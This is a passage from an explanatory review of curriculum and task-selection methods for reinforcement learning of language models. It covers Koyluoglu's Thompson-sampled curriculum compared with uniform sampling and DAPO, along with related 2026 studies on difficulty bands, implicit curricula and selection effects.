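A curriculum and the uniform sampling it is compared with should get the same number of rollouts, including any discarded or used only to measure difficulty. Each also needs its own learning rate, because tasks with varied rewards produce larger updates and the best rate may therefore differ between the two. In Koyluoglu's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, with four tasks per step and four rollouts per task, uniform sampling reached 40.95% accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 36.89% at twice that rate, so almost any curriculum would beat a baseline run only at the higher rate.

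Results also vary with the random seed. In Koyluoglu's experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs with identical settings. With two seeds per method, a difference has to exceed about 1.6 points to be statistically significant. A study would need about ten seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, but studies of task selection rarely use more than three.

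### How the Thompson-sampled curriculum works

Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), first measures the difficulty of the 37,970 mathematics problems in its training pool. The untrained model attempts each problem eight times, and TSC sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers, from zero to eight.

For each bin, TSC estimates the *reward spread*, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, that its tasks currently produce. The estimate has a mean m, initially 0.3, and a variance v, initially 0.01, which describes the uncertainty. To choose a task, TSC draws a value for each bin from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and variance, then picks a random task from the bin with the highest draw. After filling the batch this way, it generates the rollouts and trains on all of them with ordinary GRPO.

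TSC then moves the estimate for each bin it used towards the observed spread z:

v′ = v + τ

g = v′/(v′ + R)

m_new = m + g(z − m)

v_new = (1 − g)v′

R (0.0356) is the noise in a single group's spread, and τ (0.00001) is a constant that lets the estimate follow a changing policy. An unused bin's variance also grows by τ per step, up to its starting value.

Suppose the first group from bin X has four successes in eight rollouts (a spread of 0.5), and the first group from bin Y has none (a spread of 0). The weight g is 0.22, so X's estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and Y's falls to 0.23. If these were the only two bins, TSC would now pick X about 81% of the time. TSC returns slowly to a bin it has stopped picking, because 250 steps add only 0.0025 to the bin's variance.

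TSC tracks bins because it rarely draws the same task twice. In a 250-step run, the average task appears at most 0.21 times, while a bin gets 222 observations on average if the run uses eight tasks per step. Over 500 steps, TSC drew 89% of its tasks from the three bins in which the untrained model had solved three, four or five of eight attempts. These bins hold 18% of the pool. TSC also shifted toward harder tasks as the policy improved. The five-of-eight bin fell from 19% to 8% of draws, and the three-of-eight bin rose from 22% to 35%.

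### Results from 168 runs

Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling in ten batch configurations, which divide each step's rollouts differently between tasks and attempts. Each method ran with at least three learning rates per configuration and two seeds per rate, totaling 168 runs of 250 steps. The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out problems at each method's best learning rate. The untrained model scored 37.5%. Entropy measures how widely TSC spread the tasks in one step over the nine bins.

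| Tasks × rollouts | Uniform | TSC | Difference | Zero-variance groups removed | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 | 55% | 0.97 |
| 8 × 4 | 39.84% | 40.77% | +0.93 | 57% | 1.24 |
| 4 × 8 | 40.70% | 40.49% | −0.21 | 83% | 1.08 |
| 16 × 4 | 40.48% | 41.12% | +0.64 | 55% | 1.32 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 | 77% | 1.40 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 | 88% | 1.08 |
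| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 | 57% | 1.51 |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | +0.87 | 80% | 1.36 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | +0.80 | 85% | 1.46 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 | 96% | 1.18 |

The best TSC setting reached 42.9% and the best uniform setting 41.6%, so training added 5.4 points with TSC and 4.1 without it. The average difference across configurations was 0.64 points, with a standard error of 0.25. TSC scored lower in three configurations, all with four tasks per step.

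Uniform sampling can avoid unanimous results only by using larger groups, so it did best with few tasks and many rollouts per task. TSC already picks tasks with varied results, so it could use small groups and cover more tasks. TSC showed no benefit with 4 tasks × 16 rollouts but a gain of two points with 32 tasks × 4 rollouts, so a study that tested only one of these settings would have missed how much the benefit depends on the setting.

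Uniform sampling needed fewer rollouts to reach modest targets. It reached 40.5% with 4,000, whereas TSC needed 8,000. But uniform sampling levelled off at 41.6% and didn't catch up with TSC after longer training. Between steps 600 and 1,000, TSC led by an average of 1.3 points with the 8 × 8 configuration and 1.1 points with 32 × 4.

Each headline score is the best of ten configurations, so luck probably raised both. On MATH-500, a separate set of competition problems, TSC led by 0.9 and 1.0 points in the two configurations where it led by about two points on the held-out problems. After 500 steps, its average lead on MATH-500 was 0.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

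The gain also depends on the training setup. Koyluoglu trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the full models. Doubling the adapters' rank cut TSC's lead at 8 × 8 from 2.0 points to 0.5. On Qwen3-0.6B, TSC led by 0.9 to 2.9 points in three configurations. On Qwen3-4B, it led by 0.7 points after 250 steps with eight tasks per step.

With 64 tasks per step, both methods brought the 4B model to 57.6% after 500 steps, even though TSC cut the share of zero-variance groups from 54% to 14%. TSC reached the same accuracy with eight tasks per step and an eighth of the rollouts. Each 4B result comes from one run, but together they suggest that a large enough batch can make up for inefficient task selection.

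### DAPO and filters set before training

Koyluoglu also compared TSC with other selection methods at 8 × 8. One was a filter that removed tasks the untrained model always or never solved. Another used fixed weights that excluded the same tasks and favoured the harder remaining ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups in training | Training rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.24% | 46% | 16,000 |
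| Filter before training | 41.22% | 18% | 16,000 |
| Fixed weights on the bins | 41.57% | 19% | 16,000 |
| TSC | 42.25% | 11% | 16,000 |
| DAPO | 42.51% | 0% | 34,280 |

DAPO, which discards unanimous groups after generating them, matched TSC but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts. A DAPO run took 7.8 hours, compared with less than five for the other methods.

The filter and the fixed weights, which weren't updated during training, achieved half to two thirds of TSC's gain. TSC's lead over the fixed weights was 0.7 points, well within the noise for two seeds, so this experiment doesn't show that adapting during training helps. The runs may also have been too short to need much adaptation, since the pass rate in the four-of-eight bin rose only from 51% to 58% over 500 steps.

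The rollout counts exclude TSC's initial measurement of the pool, which took 303,760 rollouts, or 19 times as many as an 8 × 8 training run. DAPO doesn't need this measurement, but it generates about 18,000 more rollouts per run than TSC. TSC therefore saves rollouts overall only after about 17 runs on the same pool, or one run of more than 4,000 steps.

Koyluoglu points out that every run on a pool can share the measurement. The measurement could also cover fewer tasks. A 250-step run at 8 × 8 trains on 2,000 tasks, and measuring about a quarter of the pool would have found enough tasks in the middle bins for it. The labels don't need to be precise either. When Koyluoglu remeasured 500 tasks with 16 rollouts each, a third changed bins, but the ranking of the bins by reward spread hardly changed.

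### Code and research reports

On Python problems, where a program earns a reward only if it passes every test, training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 66.1% to 70.6% with uniform sampling and to 71.9% with TSC. TSC matched uniform sampling's best score with 16,000 training rollouts instead of 25,600. That is 9,600 fewer, but measurement used 73,800 rollouts, so the reduction is again smaller than the number used for measurement.

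In other programming tests, TSC led by 0.4 to 1.0 points on HumanEval+ and trailed by 0.6 to 1.5 on MBPP+. With eight tasks per step, its MBPP+ score was no higher than the untrained model's. Koyluoglu suggests that TSC may fit the model more closely to the format of the training problems, which specify the function to write, as HumanEval+ does. MBPP+ gives only a short description and one example test.

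The third task was to write financial research reports, which language-model judges graded against rubrics. The agent had 30 billion parameters, of which it used 3 billion at a time. Only 1.1% of its groups had zero reward variance, and the reward spread was similar for questions of different difficulty, so TSC had little basis for choosing between questions. Uniform sampling raised the score from 59.9% to 63.2% with 2,816 rollouts, and TSC reached 62.8% with 1,280. Further training didn't improve TSC's score, so the saving in rollouts depends on stopping at the right time.

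This is weak evidence for TSC. Koyluoglu ran each method once, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −3.7 to +2.6 points, so it includes no improvement from TSC. The sampler also had a fixed rule that made medium-difficulty questions about seven times as likely to be chosen as the easiest or hardest ones with the same reward spread. This rule probably influenced the choice of questions more than the learned estimates did, because the average spreads differed by less than a factor of two.

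### Wasted groups did not predict the gain

TSC aims to avoid zero-variance groups, but across the ten configurations, the share it removed had about zero correlation with how much accuracy improved. At 4 × 4 and 32 × 4, TSC removed a similar share of these groups, yet it lost 1.4 points of accuracy in one and gained 2.1 in the other.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. SPaCe is a curriculum that favours clusters of tasks with low rewards. Koyluoglu ran SPaCe and TSC on the same 21 clusters, sorted by topic and difficulty. Zero-variance groups made up 54% of SPaCe's training and 23% of TSC's, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 40.7% for SPaCe and 41.0% for TSC.

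The entropy of task bins within a step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. This entropy is zero if all tasks in a step come from one bin, and two bits if four tasks come from four different bins. Each additional bit went with a gain of about 5.1 points. TSC beat uniform sampling in every configuration above 1.14 bits and lost in every one below.

Koyluoglu then raised the entropy directly to test whether accuracy would also rise. At 8 × 8, adding randomness to the draws varied the entropy from 0.55 to 2.05 bits, but the gain showed no consistent trend. At 4 × 4, a different method spread each step's tasks more evenly over the bins and raised the entropy from 0.97 to 1.37 bits. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, less than the two points the correlation predicts, and TSC still trailed uniform sampling. By Koyluoglu's noise estimate, the standard error of that improvement is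 about 0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or close to the predicted size.

The correlation may be partly luck. The same noise estimate implies that the ten gains would have a standard deviation of 0.80 points even if TSC helped equally in every configuration, and the observed value is 1.05. Noise would account for more than half of the variance between configurations, yet entropy appears to explain 77% of it. Either the runs at the best learning rates were less noisy than average, or a repeat of the experiment would show a weaker fit. The zero correlation for removed groups is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to +0.63.

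Removing zero-variance groups may help less than expected because a higher learning rate can also compensate for the smaller updates they cause. Tuning the rate for uniform sampling therefore removes part of the advantage a curriculum would otherwise show. Selection can still make updates less noisy by including more useful tasks, but TSC has little room to improve. Its groups already had 1.7 to 2.0 times the reward spread of uniformly sampled ones, and Koyluoglu calculates that no choice of bins could raise the total advantage by more than a factor of 2.15.

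### More reliable answers to the same problems

TSC's accuracy gain came mainly from problems that the model could already sometimes solve. Averaged over the ten configurations, the model solved 15.1% of problems on every one of 16 attempts with TSC, compared with 14.2% with uniform sampling and 12.8% before training. It solved 75.0% of problems at least once with TSC and 75.5% with uniform sampling.

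After a typical TSC run, the model always solved 21 problems that it had failed at least once before training, compared with 16 after uniform sampling. The untrained model had already solved most of these in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts. With either method, the trained model solved about 36 problems that the untrained model had never solved, but it failed every attempt at 26 to 28 that the untrained model had sometimes solved. Many of these changes reflect sampling luck, since two seeds of the same method also differed by about 32 newly solved problems.

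This pattern follows from TSC's choices. The never-solved and always-solved bins hold about half of the pool but received only 0.3% of the draws.

### Moving beyond medium difficulty

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether a curriculum should stay at medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and updated the policy only on tasks whose current success rate fell within a chosen band. One version always used tasks the model solved in three to five of eight attempts. A second, staged version started with easier tasks and moved to a harder band whenever progress stalled. The table shows averages over three seeds.

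| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.44% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22% |
| Always 3–5 correct out of 8 | 64.49% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 correct | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at 1–3 correct | 64.05% |

Always choosing tasks with high reward variance gave no visible gain over plain GRPO. Moving to somewhat harder tasks raised accuracy in all three seeds, but moving to even harder ones lowered it each time. The gain of 1.4 points over the medium band is about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. The comparison favours the baselines in one respect, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score each baseline reached at any point but chose the staged checkpoint on separate problems. However, they didn't equalise rollouts across methods, and tasks outside the band still needed eight rollouts before the system could reject them. Each update also used only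 one task, so the results may not carry over to large batches.

The fixed order did well even though its difficulty estimates became outdated. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 problems during plain GRPO and found that only 21% of those that started in the medium-difficulty band ended there. The difficulty ranking of all the problems changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. An easy-to-hard order depends only on this ranking, whereas selecting a narrow band requires current pass rates.

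In Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, the task is Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines two to five given numbers into a target. Both of their curricula move from easier to harder problems. The adaptive one tests the policy every 100 steps, speeds up if it is ahead of schedule, and brings back more easy problems if it starts to forget them. These are the accuracies of a 3B model:

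| Seed | Plain GRPO | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Mean | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

Plain GRPO collapsed in two runs, which account for 77% of the adaptive schedule's average lead over it. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on all four seeds, but the margins were uneven, and a paired test on the four differences gives a p-value of about 0.11. Pant and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They had also used seed 42 to set up the controller. Training with the adaptive schedule took longer, partly because of the probes (12.9 hours in one run, compared with 11.5 for the fixed schedule and 10.8 for plain GRPO).

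On seed 43, preventing the controller from widening its range of difficulties cut accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%. But the controller had widened the range only slightly in the original run, so the large drop looks more like a result of unstable training than evidence that widening the range helped.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training on a uniform mixture of tasks beat training in stages when both used 220,000 tasks. They trained a 107-million-parameter model on puzzles about people and objects, varying the length of the reasoning and the number of distractions. With three easy-to-hard stages, accuracy was 6.1 points lower than with the mixture when the stages followed reasoning length, and 3.7 points lower when they followed distractions. Six stages did worse than three. Hard-to-easy training also did worse than the mixture,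 but only by 4.3 points for reasoning length and 2.0 for distractions.

The easy-to-hard stages helped on harder puzzles, but performance elsewhere got worse. Zhu and colleagues explain that training on a new stage can overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones, so a policy may look better on hard tasks because it practised them last. The stages didn't adapt to the policy's results or include any review of old tasks, so the experiment is evidence against rigid schedules more than against adaptive selection. It also used only one training run per schedule.

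### When selection has no visible effect

The benefit of selection may depend on the pool and the model. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) scored each problem by how strongly it activated 46 attention heads, model components that seemed to matter more for hard reasoning than for simple arithmetic. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the top, middle or bottom tenth of a varied pool of 17,000 problems, or on a random tenth.

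The bottom tenth beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks but trailed it by 0.6 and 1.6 points on two others. With a 1.5B model, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth on three of four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could rarely solve the bottom-tenth problems, so those problems produced few useful rewards. A control that scored problems with randomly chosen heads reached 85.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% for the bottom tenth, though its results varied a lot between seeds. The reasoning heads may therefore explain little of the gain.

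On a narrower pool of 8,523 olympiad problems, the highest-ranked problems, the lowest-ranked problems and a random selection all gave similar results. This supports the idea that selection matters less when the pool has already been curated. But with three seeds and standard deviations of up to about three points, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

Chen and colleagues also found almost no correlation between reward during training and accuracy on new problems. Training on the bottom tenth gave an average reward of 0.27 and the best results of seven training sets on three benchmarks. Training on a set that an earlier method had selected by how rewards changed during training gave a reward of 0.78 but worse results than random selection on the hardest benchmark.

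The share of zero-variance groups tracked benchmark scores more closely in their data than in Koyluoglu's. Across the seven sets, the average score on the five main benchmarks had a correlation of −0.82 with the share of zero-variance groups at the end of training, so sets with fewer such groups tended to do better. However, the averages differ by only 1.6 points, and the correlation weakens to −0.42 without the two most extreme sets.

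### Implicit curricula

Uniform sampling may be hard to beat because a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks can learn the easy ones first without a set curriculum. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order can emerge in a simplified model that has to carry out L steps in sequence and is rewarded only if the final result is correct. The model can already perform each step but has to learn which instruction to apply when.

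If Δ is roughly the probability of getting a single step right, the chance of success on a task of L steps is about Δ^L. The learning signal is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), so it is tiny while long tasks almost always fail and shrinks again once the policy has mastered them. The next table shows the pass rate, with the reward variance in brackets, assuming for simplicity that Δ is the same for every length.

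| Step reliability Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% (0.14) | 0.5% (0.005) | <0.1% (<0.001) |
| 0.90 | 59% (0.24) | 21% (0.16) | 0.9% (0.009) |
| 0.97 | 86% (0.12) | 63% (0.23) | 25% (0.19) |
| 0.99 | 95% (0.05) | 86% (0.12) | 64% (0.23) |

The short tasks have the highest reward variance at first, then the medium ones, and finally the long ones. A policy trained equally on all three lengths will therefore learn mostly from the short tasks at first and move on to the longer ones as it improves. A scheduler that picks high-variance tasks follows much the same order. It avoids the rollouts that uniform sampling uses on the other tasks, but it may not greatly change what the policy learns.

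This ordering works smoothly only if the pool has no large gaps in difficulty. Huang and colleagues show that when each task length is a moderate multiple of the previous one, the policy starts improving on the next length before it has mastered the current one. When the multiple is large, the signal from the shorter tasks has almost disappeared by the time the longer ones become learnable, and training hits a long plateau.

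Language models trained to multiply numbers showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but it never solved a five-digit problem in 1,000 steps of training on five-digit numbers alone. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the model learned longer multiplications one after another. When the mixture included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero.

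The proof applies to a one-layer attention model and to tasks that differ only in length. Hard problems in a real pool may need knowledge that the easier ones don't teach. Unstable training can also interrupt the process, as the collapsed Countdown runs suggest.
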